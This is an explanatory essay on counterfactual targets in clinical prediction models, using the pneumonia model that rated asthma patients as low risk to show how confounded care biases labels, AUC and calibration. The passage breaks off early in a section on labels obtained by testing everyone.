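# Counterfactual targets in healthcare prediction: why the outcome doctors want predicted cannot be labelled directly

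## What doctors want predicted and what records contain

In healthcare prediction, a counterfactual target is a quantity defined under conditions that did not hold for some or all of the patients in the data. One example is the outcome a patient could expect if all patients received the same care. Another is the chance that a patient has a disease, estimated as if doctors had tested everyone with the same symptoms. Hospitals record what happened under the care and tests that patients actually received, which depended on who the patients were. Developers still train prediction models on these records, and doctors use the predictions to decide whom to treat and whom to test.

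The gap between what doctors want predicted and what records contain can do harm. In the 1990s, a model meant to guide hospital admission for pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, apparently because hospitals had treated them so intensively. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the philosopher of science Eran Tal calls the general problem target specification bias. It is a mismatch between the target variable as the decision maker defines it and the recorded outcome, and it remains even when the outcome is recorded perfectly.

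### How developers build and score a prediction model

A supervised prediction model is trained on past cases in which the answer is known. Each case has features, such as age, blood pressure or the type of operation planned, and a label, the recorded outcome or diagnosis that the model learns to reproduce. For a skin cancer model, the label might be a pathologist's reading of a biopsy. An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the labels, and the developers then check the match on cases they held back.

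Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model*, used records of 38,656 planned operations at a London hospital trust. Their label was whether the patient went to intensive care after surgery. The simpler of their two models used 31 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and characteristics of the operation. They trained on the earliest 70% of the records, tuned on the next 15% and tested on the last 15%. They then ran the model silently for three weeks in 2024 on patients who had not yet had their operations.

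Such a model outputs a probability for each patient, and two measures of its quality are common. The first is discrimination, usually reported as the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one patient who had the event and one who did not, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it. If two patients died and three survived, there are six pairs, and a model that ranks five of them correctly has an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The London model reached 0.88 one day before surgery.

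The second measure is calibration, or how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the event. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 5% each, about ten of them should have the event.

A model can discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give an extreme example with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then get advice against the more extensive operation. They also warn that good discrimination and good calibration together do not show that a model should guide decisions, because neither measure accounts for the harm of a wrong decision.

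Developers compute AUC and calibration by comparing a model's outputs with labels. If the label differs from what the doctor wanted to know, good results on both show only that the model predicts the label well.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write A = 1 if a patient received a treatment and A = 0 if not. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), which are the outcomes the patient would have with and without the treatment. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can observe both for the same person. The table shows four invented patients, where 1 means death within a year and 0 means survival.

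| Patient | Treatment given (A) | Recorded outcome (Y) | Y(1), with treatment | Y(0), without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Boris | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | | 1 |

The consistency condition fills half the cells, because under it the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment the patient received, or Y = Y(A). Anna got the treatment and survived, so her Y(1) is 0 and her Y(0) stays blank.

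Whether the treatment helped or harmed these patients depends on the values missing from the table. One of the two treated patients died, and so did one of the two untreated patients, so the treatment appears to have no effect. If Anna and Boris were sicker to begin with and would both have died without treatment, then three of the four patients would have died untreated, and the treatment saved Anna. If both would have survived without it, then only one of the four would have died untreated, and the treatment killed Boris. The table is compatible with both possibilities. More patients of the same kind would not help, because each new row would also have a blank. To estimate the missing values, even on average, statisticians need assumptions from outside the data, chiefly exchangeability (treated and untreated patients with the same measured features have the same potential outcomes, on average)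 and positivity (every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment).

Consistency is an assumption too, though usually a milder one. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes how it could fail. If a treatment did not exist, patients who knew this might take fewer risks with their health. Their outcomes would then differ from those of untreated patients in the real world, where the treatment does exist, and the recorded values of Y(0) would be the wrong ones to use.

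### The target for treating and the target for testing

An ordinary prediction model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the recorded outcome among patients with features X. A doctor weighing a treatment wants P(Y(a) = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome if patients with those features received treatment a. By consistency, the first quantity is a blend:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(A = 1 | X) × P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1, X) + P(A = 0 | X) × P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0, X)

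Suppose that patients with certain features have a 20% risk of death without treatment and a 5% risk with it, and that doctors treated two thirds of them at random. The records will show a death rate of 10%, and a perfectly calibrated model will predict 10%. That figure is correct for the group as long as doctors keep treating two thirds of it. But it is wrong for any one patient, whose risk is 5% if the doctor treats them and 20% if not. In practice, doctors seldom choose patients at random. They treat those who seem to need it most, so the recorded death rates with and without treatment describe different sorts of patients.

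This is why a decision to treat calls for the first kind of counterfactual target. Tal lists how a patient's characteristics shape their care: doctors respond to severity, age and medical history, some patients refuse treatment, and the range and quality of available care vary with class and ethnicity. All of these affect the recorded outcome. To find out what difference an intervention would make, the doctor needs to know how different patients would fare under the same intervention. Tal calls this a *ceteris paribus* prognosis, from the Latin for "other things being equal". One patient can have several, such as the expected outcome if everyone received treatment T1, if everyone received T2, and if nobody received any treatment.

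"The same care" must be specified before anyone can estimate a prognosis under it. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, make this point about estimands in general, meaning the exact quantities that analyses set out to estimate. They argue that "semaglutide therapy" is an incomplete description of a treatment for diabetes. Under a sensible strategy, a patient who stops the drug because of serious side effects is still following the plan, while one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has departed from it. Until analysts settle such questions, they cannot say which patients received the treatment. Tal's pneumonia scenario, in which all patients receive "the same quality of care", would also need more detail, because care at home and care on a ward could each be given equally to everyone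 but would produce different prognoses.

A doctor deciding whether to order a test needs the second kind of target. The doctor wants to know how likely the test is to find something, and so needs the patient's risk of having the condition, whether or not anyone would otherwise have diagnosed it. The label, however, is a recorded diagnosis, which depends on both the disease and whether anyone looked for it. Tal notes that doctors offer different tests to patients with similar symptoms, depending on age, sex and known risk groups, that the same test can be more sensitive in some patients than in others, and that access and refusal also vary. A model that accurately predicts recorded diagnoses has to reflect all of these differences. In the same potential-outcome notation, a is now a timely and accurate test, and Y(a) is the diagnosis the patient would receive if given that test.

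Using the recorded diagnosis in place of the outcome doctors want predicted can perpetuate gaps in testing. If doctors rarely tested a certain group, few people in it have a recorded diagnosis, so the model gives the group a low probability, which then looks like a reason not to test them.

### Forecasts and predictions under an action

A forecast estimates what will happen if doctors and patients behave much as they did in the data, whereas a prediction under an action estimates what would happen if someone took a specified step. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, call the second task counterfactual prediction and illustrate the difference with heart failure. A model may be excellent at identifying the patients who will die within five years, and a previous hospital stay may be one of its best predictors. This does not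 mean that admitting fewer patients would prevent deaths, and the model would not help anyone choose between a heart transplant and drugs.

A patient's risk under current treatment patterns can differ a good deal from their risk without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) used data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimated a 43% risk of dying within ten years if transplants remained as available as in recent years. If nobody received a transplant, the estimate was 59% to 62%, depending on the method. Their model used only age and type of dialysis, and they meant it as an illustration, not for clinical use. The 43% estimate suits a patient making plans for the next decade, while a patient considering a transplant needs the higher estimate and an estimate of the risk after a transplant.

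Including treatment as a feature in an ordinary model and switching it on or off does not reliably predict what would happen under each choice. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, tried this with a cardiovascular model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gave a five-year risk of 11%. With the medication switched off and everything else unchanged, it gave 8%. If the difference were the effect of stopping the drug, she would be better off without it. The more likely explanation is that people on the medication were at higher risk because of a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. The 8% is a reasonable forecast for women who are not on the drug, but they differ from women who take it and might stop.

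Leaving treatment out of the model does not solve the problem either. The model then estimates risk "under current care", and a low value may mean only that current care works well for such patients. If doctors cut back that care because the predicted risk is low, the risk could rise. A high value is less dangerous but still of limited use, because it does not show how much the risk would fall with more aggressive treatment.

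*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that "causal identification does not ensure useful individual prediction". For example, a doctor may know from a trial that a drug lowers the risk of death by three percentage points on average and still not know whether a particular patient's risk is 4% or 40%.

In some fields the distinction hardly matters. Hernán and colleagues give the example of the game of Go, where the rules are fully known and a program can play as many games as needed, so a purely predictive system can work out what each move would lead to. They contrast this with the effect of different doses of epoetin, an anaemia drug, on deaths among people with kidney disease, where the rules are only partly known.

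Many medical uses need only a forecast. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues mention care planning and psychological support for patients. Bed planning is perhaps the clearest case. According to *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, planners care less about any one patient than about how many to expect, and individual probabilities can be combined to give that number. If ten patients each have a 20% chance of needing a bed, the expected number of beds is two. Hunter and colleagues made forecasts this way for intensive care and compared them with the hospitals' existing booking system. One day ahead, the forecast's typical error at the largest site was 1.28 beds, compared with 1.64 for the booking system. At another site the errors were 0.76 and 1.16. At the third site the booking system did better, and the errors were 1.46 for the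 forecast and 0.97 for the booking system.

The planner wants to know how many patients will arrive given how surgeons and anaesthetists decide, so the prediction should reflect their habits. The same model would be a poor guide to which patients need intensive care. Hunter and colleagues note that clinicians' thresholds for requesting an intensive care bed vary widely, and that some high-risk patients go to general wards because no bed is free. A doctor choosing between intensive care and a general ward wants to know how this patient would do on the ward, but the label records only where earlier patients were sent.

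## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

The pneumonia model came from a mid-1990s research project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The project was meant to cut costs by finding patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home. The target variable was therefore a patient's risk of death if treated at home, but the project's main dataset included only patients whom doctors had admitted to hospital.

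### Eight models of death in hospital

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. They built eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods ranged from logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a patient's features into a probability, to a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights. Clinical experts chose 46 features, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The label was death in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% of the patients died.

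The team's main measure was the death rate among patients predicted to survive, rather than the AUC. They used each model to select a given share of the patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those patients had died. When the share was about 30% of the test patients, or roughly 1,300 people, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, whichever model was used. This measure suits the decision because the worst mistake is to send home someone who then dies. The eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other at every share from 10% to 60%. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need at least 27,000 patients, and over two million for some comparisons, to show that another model's error rate differed from that of logistic regression.

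All the deaths in this comparison happened under hospital care. To apply the results to home treatment, the team assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability at home. In potential-outcome notation, they assumed that a low P(Y(hospital) = 1 | X) implies a low P(Y(home) = 1 | X). They could not test this assumption with their records because positivity failed completely, as no patient in them had stayed at home.

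The team stated the assumption openly. They wrote that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because it would send some severely ill patients home. They proposed instead to randomise doctors, giving only some of them access to the model, and to compare patient outcomes between the two groups. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with the same records in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). They named their model's two outputs "low risk" and "high risk" because it had learned only the risk of dying as an inpatient.

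### Testing the assumption with patients treated at home

The project later used a second dataset, which did include people treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. Their label was a "dire outcome", defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

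At the threshold examined in the paper, the best neural network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Five of the 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The network therefore seemed able to send more people home at no extra risk, which the paper estimated could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. But doctors had admitted 132 of the network's 394 patients, and nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home. The paper assumed that their outcomes would have been the same at home.

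Their figures allow a rough check of whether doctors noticed signs of illness that the network missed. Of the five dire outcomes among patients treated at home, three occurred in a group of 18 whom the network would have admitted. The other two occurred among the 262 whom the network would also have treated at home, a rate of 0.8%. The network would have treated at home another 132 patients whom doctors admitted, and three of these must have had dire outcomes, a rate of 2.3%. A difference in this direction is what one would expect if doctors had noticed such signs, but five events are too few to settle the question.

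A trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, cited by Cooper and colleagues, supports the assumption better. Giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Still, an average over all patients could hide harm to a small group, such as people with asthma.

### The asthma rule and the neural network

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the asthma problem. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, where one of the methods being evaluated produced readable if-then rules. On one of the pneumonia datasets, this method learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The researchers considered this plainly the wrong way round for a model that would advise on admission.

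The neural network was the most accurate candidate for a clinical trial, but its lead depended on the dataset. On the 14,199 inpatients, its AUC was only about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues also mention a much wider gap on another dataset, 0.86 against 0.77, which matches the 2005 results for dire outcomes (0.863 and 0.774). But in those results, logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients and did worse when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how the team selected the model's variables.

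The team decided not to use the network on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had certainly found it too, although they could not see it in the network's weights. They could have dealt with asthma by retraining the network without asthma patients, removing the asthma feature or altering those patients' labels, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. In their hypothetical example, pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and advised against admitting them.

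The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but through a single negative weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive.

### What a readable model found

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the data on the 14,199 inpatients to build an accurate and readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. Each of its 46 features has a curve showing how much a given value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score, and ten heat maps do the same for pairs of features. The model adds up these contributions and converts the total into a probability. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

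The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and more aggressively. They also noticed a jump in risk at about age 86, and suggested that doctors might treat very old patients differently or that the jump might be an artefact of the model.

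A developer can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or editing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but neither change makes the model estimate the counterfactual target. Deleting the term gives asthma patients the same risk as otherwise similar patients, and the records give no reason to think that is correct. Editing the term requires an estimate of asthma's effect from a source other than the records. If the developer removes the asthma feature and retrains the model, correlated features such as wheezing may reproduce part of its effect.

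Readability also helps only when the reader can tell that a pattern is wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. If intensive treatment had lowered another group's risk from very high to slightly above average, the model would have shown above-average risk for that group, as doctors expected, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

### Was intensive care the reason?

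Caruana and colleagues attribute the asthma pattern to the care these patients received. They write that hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk of death fell below that of the general population. Without hospital treatment, the asthma patients' risk would have been much higher.

The lower death rate among asthma patients was measured, but the explanation for it is an inference, and the paper gives no figures to support it. None of the 46 features records whether a patient went to intensive care, so the models' data could not confirm the explanation. The dataset also had no patients treated at home, so the claim about what would have happened outside hospital is a clinical judgement, though a plausible one.

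Later studies have also found a low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014) used records of all hospital stays in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010. It compared 2,700 pneumonia patients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease, matched by age, sex and month of admission. In hospital, 1.4% of the asthma patients died, compared with 4.8% of the others, even though the asthma patients had more additional illnesses. Patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease also died slightly less often than their matched controls (5.8% against 6.7%), which fits the pattern for chronic lung disease in Caruana's model.

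The Swiss data also lacked information on intensive care. Dusemund and colleagues consider several explanations: patients who know their lungs are weak may seek help sooner, doctors may admit them with milder pneumonia or watch them more closely, and inhaled steroids, a standard asthma treatment, may dampen inflammation in the lungs. They doubt that earlier attention was the main reason, because patients with heart failure, who also see doctors often, died more often than their controls. That comparison is weak evidence, since heart failure is dangerous in itself.

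The British study *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2012) covered 1,520 patients admitted during the 2009 flu pandemic. Among those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed high-dependency or intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. At most 11.2% of the asthma patients therefore received such care, so it was not their usual treatment. Their illness was not milder on arrival, when 68% were in severe respiratory distress, compared with 35% of the others.

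Two differences from before admission accounted for much of the gap. More of the asthma patients reached hospital within four days of their first symptoms, and 53% of them already used inhaled steroids, compared with 4.5% of the other patients. Before adjustment, asthma patients had about half the odds of a severe outcome that other patients had (an odds ratio of 0.51). After Myles and colleagues adjusted for both differences, the ratio rose to 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.17, which is compatible with either no remaining difference or a large one. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* questions the role of steroids, because patients without asthma who took them did no better, and suggests that the airway disease itself may be protective.

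Other findings also suggest that intensive care doesn't fully explain the lower death rate among patients with asthma. In *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases*, only 19 of 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or another chronic airway disease went to intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers only intensive care patients with severe sepsis. After adjustment for other differences, those with stable asthma still had a 28-day death rate about 35% lower than those without asthma.

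The pattern does not appear in every study. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found similar mortality in pneumonia patients with and without asthma. Only 139 of their 4,079 patients had asthma, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

None of these studies shows where American hospitals put asthma patients in 1987 and 1988. Most of the British flu patients did not have pneumonia, and their median age was 26. Intensive care may well explain the asthma patients' lower risk in the original data, but given the later evidence, that explanation can't be treated as established.

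If intensive care kept asthma patients alive, giving everyone the same hospital treatment would reveal their higher risk. If they survived because they arrived sooner or had been taking steroids, they would still be at lower risk under equal treatment from admission onwards. The model's ranking could then be right for comparing patients under the same hospital care, but it would still not give the risk of sending any of them home, which the project set out to learn.

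### How unequal care can reverse a ranking

Intensive care could nevertheless have produced the pattern, and a short calculation shows how. The earlier formula for treated and untreated patients extends to any number of treatments, as a sum over each treatment a:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Σₐ P(A = a | X) × P(Y(a) = 1 | X, A = a)

The recorded risk is an average of the risks under different kinds of care, weighted by how often doctors chose each kind. Two groups can have different recorded risks because their illness differs, their care differs, or both.

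The numbers below are invented for a hospital with two kinds of care, ordinary and intensive. In this example, the hospital assigns care at random within each group, so the patients who receive each kind of care are typical of their group.

| Group | Risk of death under ordinary care | Risk of death under intensive care | Share given intensive care | Recorded death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |
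| No asthma | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |

For asthma patients, the recorded death rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%. For the others, it is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2%. Asthma patients therefore have the lower recorded death rate, even though they are at higher risk under either kind of care. If the hospital gave intensive care to half of each group, the rates would be 13% for asthma patients and 8% for the others, reversing the ranking. If only the asthma patients' care changed, the ranking would reverse once fewer than about 63% of them received intensive care.

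In this example, intensive care lowers asthma patients' risk of death by 14 percentage points, compared with 8 for the other patients. If doctors withheld it because of the 7.4% figure, the asthma patients' death rate would rise towards 20%.

The example assumes random assignment, so splitting the records by type of care would show the correct risk for each. In practice, doctors choose which patients get which care. Suppose they kept only the mildest 10% of asthma patients on the ordinary ward, and those patients had a 5% risk of dying there. The records would show that 5% of asthma patients died under ordinary care, compared with 12% of other patients, even though the average asthma patient would still face a 20% risk on that ward. Asthma patients would therefore wrongly appear to be at lower risk even after the records were split by treatment.

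### Why more data would not reveal the error

With more patients from the same hospital, a model's estimate for the asthma group would get closer to 7.4%, the group's death rate under the treatment the hospital gave, rather than to 20% or 6%. A more flexible model would learn the same figure, perhaps from fewer patients.

Testing on held-out patients would not expose the problem either, because those patients received the same pattern of care. About 74 of 1,000 new asthma patients would die, so a model that predicted a 7.4% risk of death would look perfectly calibrated, while one that gave their true risk under ordinary care would predict 200 deaths and look badly wrong.

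The misleading ranking would also get the higher AUC. Suppose the test set has 1,000 patients from each group and the model's only input is whether a patient has asthma. If it ranks asthma patients as lower risk, its AUC is about 0.56, counting ties as half. If it ranks them as higher risk, which is correct under either kind of care, its AUC is about 0.44, worse than guessing. A developer who chose between these models by AUC would pick the wrong one for making decisions about care.

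When the 1997 team trained neural networks on between 100 and 6,000 patients, the error rate levelled off at about 3,000. They concluded that more patients from the same population, with the same features, were unlikely to improve the network. The close agreement between their eight models was also no safeguard, because all eight had learned from the same labels.

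## Why these targets have no direct labels

All eight pneumonia models learned from the same labels. Tal argues that for many medical decisions hospitals cannot collect better labels, because even the best records cannot include the outcome doctors want predicted. He is right about some targets but overstates the case for others. The distinction matters because a developer who believes a label is unobtainable will not try to obtain it.

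### Tal's argument

Tal takes from the science of measurement a distinction between defining a quantity and operationalising it, which means choosing something observable to stand in for it. In a skin cancer model, the target might be the risk that a lesion is cancerous, and the biopsy result stands in for it. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A label is an observable stand-in for the target variable, not the target itself.
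2. Even a perfect label describes the actual world, in which patients' characteristics affected their care and their tests.
3. Decision makers usually define the target for a world in which care or testing does not vary with the patient.
4. Nobody can collect data from that world, so analysts must infer the target from actual data, using assumptions.

The skin cancer model illustrates the second and third steps. In the United States, doctors typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage than white patients, so the data may include few early-stage samples from Black patients. Even if every biopsy result in the data is correct, a doctor who wants to know whether a lesion is dangerous needs the diagnosis the patient would have received if diagnosis had been equally reliable for both groups.

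Tal draws the two worlds as a diagram with three variables: the patient's features, the medical interventions and the outcome. The only difference in the target world is that features don't influence interventions, so patients can still respond differently to the same treatment.

### From the record to the target

Tal describes a series of stand-ins between the target and the data. The first is the intended label, which a perfectly collected dataset would contain. The second is the actual label, such as the result of a fallible test, and the third is the database entry. A different error can arise at each step.

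| Error | What differs | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording error | The database entry and the event or result | A clerk enters a positive test as negative | Check the records |
| Label bias | The actual label and the intended label | A biopsy misses a cancer | Use a better test or a more representative sample |
| Target specification bias | The intended label and the target | A patient truly survived, but in intensive care, and the doctor wants to know the risk at home | Infer the target, using assumptions |

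Proxy bias, as Tal uses the term, arises when the label and the target are different kinds of thing, as when a developer uses the cost of care to represent illness. The developer can fix that by choosing a label of the right kind, such as a direct measure of how ill patients were. Target specification bias would remain, because that measure would partly reflect the treatment patients had already received.

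A measurement can be reliable even when a long chain connects it to its definition. The kilogram is defined by physical constants, including the speed of light, but a kitchen scale calibrated only against a metal weight still works well. Tal attributes this to the stable and well-known relationships along the chain. The relationship between survival in hospital and survival at home is neither stable nor well known, and it can change whenever a hospital changes its admission policy.

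In a 2023 summary of his paper, Tal adds that target specification bias tends to become more pronounced as data quality improves. In the previous section's invented hospital, for example, asthma patients had the lower recorded death rate (7.4% against 11.2%) despite their higher risk. If the two groups were the same size and clerks had recorded asthma status wrongly for one patient in five, the recorded death rates would be about 8.2% and 10.4%. Correcting the records would widen the misleading gap from 2.3 percentage points to 3.8.

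The claim holds for cleaner records of the same variables, but not for every improvement in data. If the hospital started recording who went to intensive care and why, analysts could compare patients who received the same care, and the bias might shrink.

### The comparison with the second

Tal uses timekeeping as a model for handling such a gap. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), on its *SI unit* page, defines the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in an unperturbed caesium-133 atom. No clock contains an unperturbed atom, which Tal explains is one free of gravitational and magnetic fields, thermal radiation and interactions with other atoms.

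More than a dozen laboratory clocks serve as the world's primary standards, and they tick at slightly different rates because conditions inside them differ. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, estimate how far each clock departs from the definition of the second and treat none of them as perfectly accurate.

For example, collisions between atoms shift a clock's frequency, so metrologists vary the density of the caesium and work out what the frequency would be at zero density. If the shift is proportional to density, two measurements are enough:

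f(zero density) = 2 × f(half density) − f(full density)

The clock's stated uncertainty includes the uncertainty of this estimate. When someone calibrates a cheaper clock against the standard, the calculation also accounts for the standard's own errors. Tal wants developers to report the accuracy of medical models in the same way, relative to the target as defined.

Tal concedes several differences between clocks and prediction models. The most serious is that a prediction model is a model of the data, while metrologists model the clock itself and base their corrections on how it produces its ticks. BIPM requires that the operation of a primary method "can be completely described and understood". Nobody has such an account of how a hospital produces its death records, which depend on what each doctor noticed at the bedside.

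Hospitals also can't vary care as freely as metrologists can vary the density of identical atoms, and each patient goes through an illness only once.

The corrections also differ greatly in size. Arias et al. (2019) report that newer optical clocks have reached uncertainties of about 10⁻¹⁶ relative to caesium, or roughly one second in 300 million years. In the Dutch dialysis data, the correction for a world without transplants was 16 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method.

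Comparing independent clocks is also a better way to find errors than comparing hospitals, because each laboratory's clock has its own peculiarities. Hospitals that follow the same guidelines will treat asthma patients alike, so a flawed model trained at one may pass its test at all the others.

The comparison overstates medicine's difficulty in one respect, though, because many patients have received exactly the treatment a doctor is asking about, while no caesium atom has ever been free of perturbation.

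### How far "cannot" holds

Only some of these targets fit Tal's claim that labels are unattainable because the conditions that define the targets never hold.

| Target | Who has a recorded value | What could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome under one available treatment | Patients who received that treatment | One arm of a randomised trial |
| Outcome under equal or ideal care | Almost nobody | A trial of a care plan close to the ideal, plus assumptions |
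| Outcome in a society without health inequality | Nobody | Inference alone |

**One available treatment.** By consistency, a patient who received treatment a has a recorded value of Y(a). The trouble in hospital records is that doctors chose who received it. In a randomised trial chance decides, so the patients in each arm are typical of everyone in the trial, and

P(Y = 1 | A = a, X) = P(Y(a) = 1 | X)

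A model trained on data from that arm has the target itself as its label. In Tal's imagined world all patients receive the treatment, whereas in a trial only some do, but this difference matters only if one patient's treatment affects another's outcome, as when a vaccine slows an epidemic or extra admissions fill the last intensive care beds.

Trials aren't always possible. Tal distinguishes practical obstacles from ethical or legal ones, and he puts the pneumonia case in the second group because removing the influence of asthma on care would have meant withholding special treatment from asthma patients. Researchers could in principle have obtained that label, but doing so would have been wrong.

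Even a perfect trial cannot measure the difference that treatment makes to a particular patient, because it cannot record the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a doctor who cares whether the treatment changed the outcome, as well as whether the patient survived. Such a doctor needs both potential outcomes for the same patient.

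Suppose 20% of untreated patients and 10% of treated patients die in a trial. The treatment may have saved 10% of patients and harmed none, or it may have saved 20% and killed another 10%. Both possibilities fit the results, however large the trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that joint outcomes, meaning what would happen to the same patient with and without treatment, cannot be determined without assumptions like monotonicity. Here, monotonicity would mean that the treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it.

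Even when a treatment is available, its outcome can go unrecorded for the patients for whom a prediction matters most. Shen, Huang and colleagues (*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. The target was the chance of recovery if life support continued. The records contained a usable outcome for 1,068 patients, 726 of whom recovered. For the other 1,429, doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment, or another crisis such as multiple organ failure had intervened, so nobody knows whether they would otherwise have recovered.

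Experts made informed guesses in place of the missing labels. For each of the 1,429 cases, three to five experts read a summary and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from no chance to more likely than not.

Shen and colleagues then trained a neural network on the 1,068 known outcomes alone. For the other patients, its predictions differed from the experts' mean estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because the predictions were more optimistic. When the researchers also trained the network to match the experts, and gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly, the difference fell to 5 points.

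The closer match made the predictions for patients with known outcomes much worse. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose from 0.116 to 0.407. Predicting 50% for every patient would score 0.25. The AUC, which measures how well the predictions rank patients, hardly changed (0.882 and 0.884), so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem.

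The network used only nine features, including age, heart rhythm and an early score for movement. A plausible explanation is that doctors at the bedside could tell apart patients with the same values for these features, so lowering the network's estimates for one group also lowered them for the other.

Shen and colleagues stress that the experts' estimates are not true outcomes. Doctors withdraw life support so often that the experts have probably rarely seen what happens to such patients when it continues. These data can't show whether the experts are too pessimistic, but if they are, a model that matches their estimates will be too.

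Tal quotes Paulus and Kent, who describe mortality under ideal care as the true outcome of interest for models used to judge when treatment is futile. Some patients may have received ideal care by luck, but hospital records don't identify which ones.

Outcomes under equal care are easier to label if equal care means a single treatment already in use, because a trial of that treatment supplies the label. Labelling is harder if equal care means the same promptness, skill and attention for everyone. A trial that assigned patients to a detailed care plan could come closer, but its results would be specific to the staff and hospitals that took part. If every hospital adopted the plan, the extra demand might lower the quality of care for all.

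**A society without health inequality.** Tal observes that nobody can remove systematic health inequalities from society before collecting the data. No trial arm can reproduce a society without them. Patients in that society would also be different, because inequality affects blood pressure, smoking and the age at which people fall ill, all of which are features in the model. An analyst predicting what would happen there to "a patient like this one" would first have to decide whether to use the patient's current blood pressure or the blood pressure she would have had without inequality.

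### What testing everyone would supply

For diagnosis, the missing labels are often within reach. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) writes the recorded label as a product:

recorded label = y × t

Here y is 1 if the patient has the disease, and t is 1 if someone tested them. An untested patient has a recorded label of 0 whether or not they are ill. If everyone is tested, t is always 1 and the recorded label equals y.

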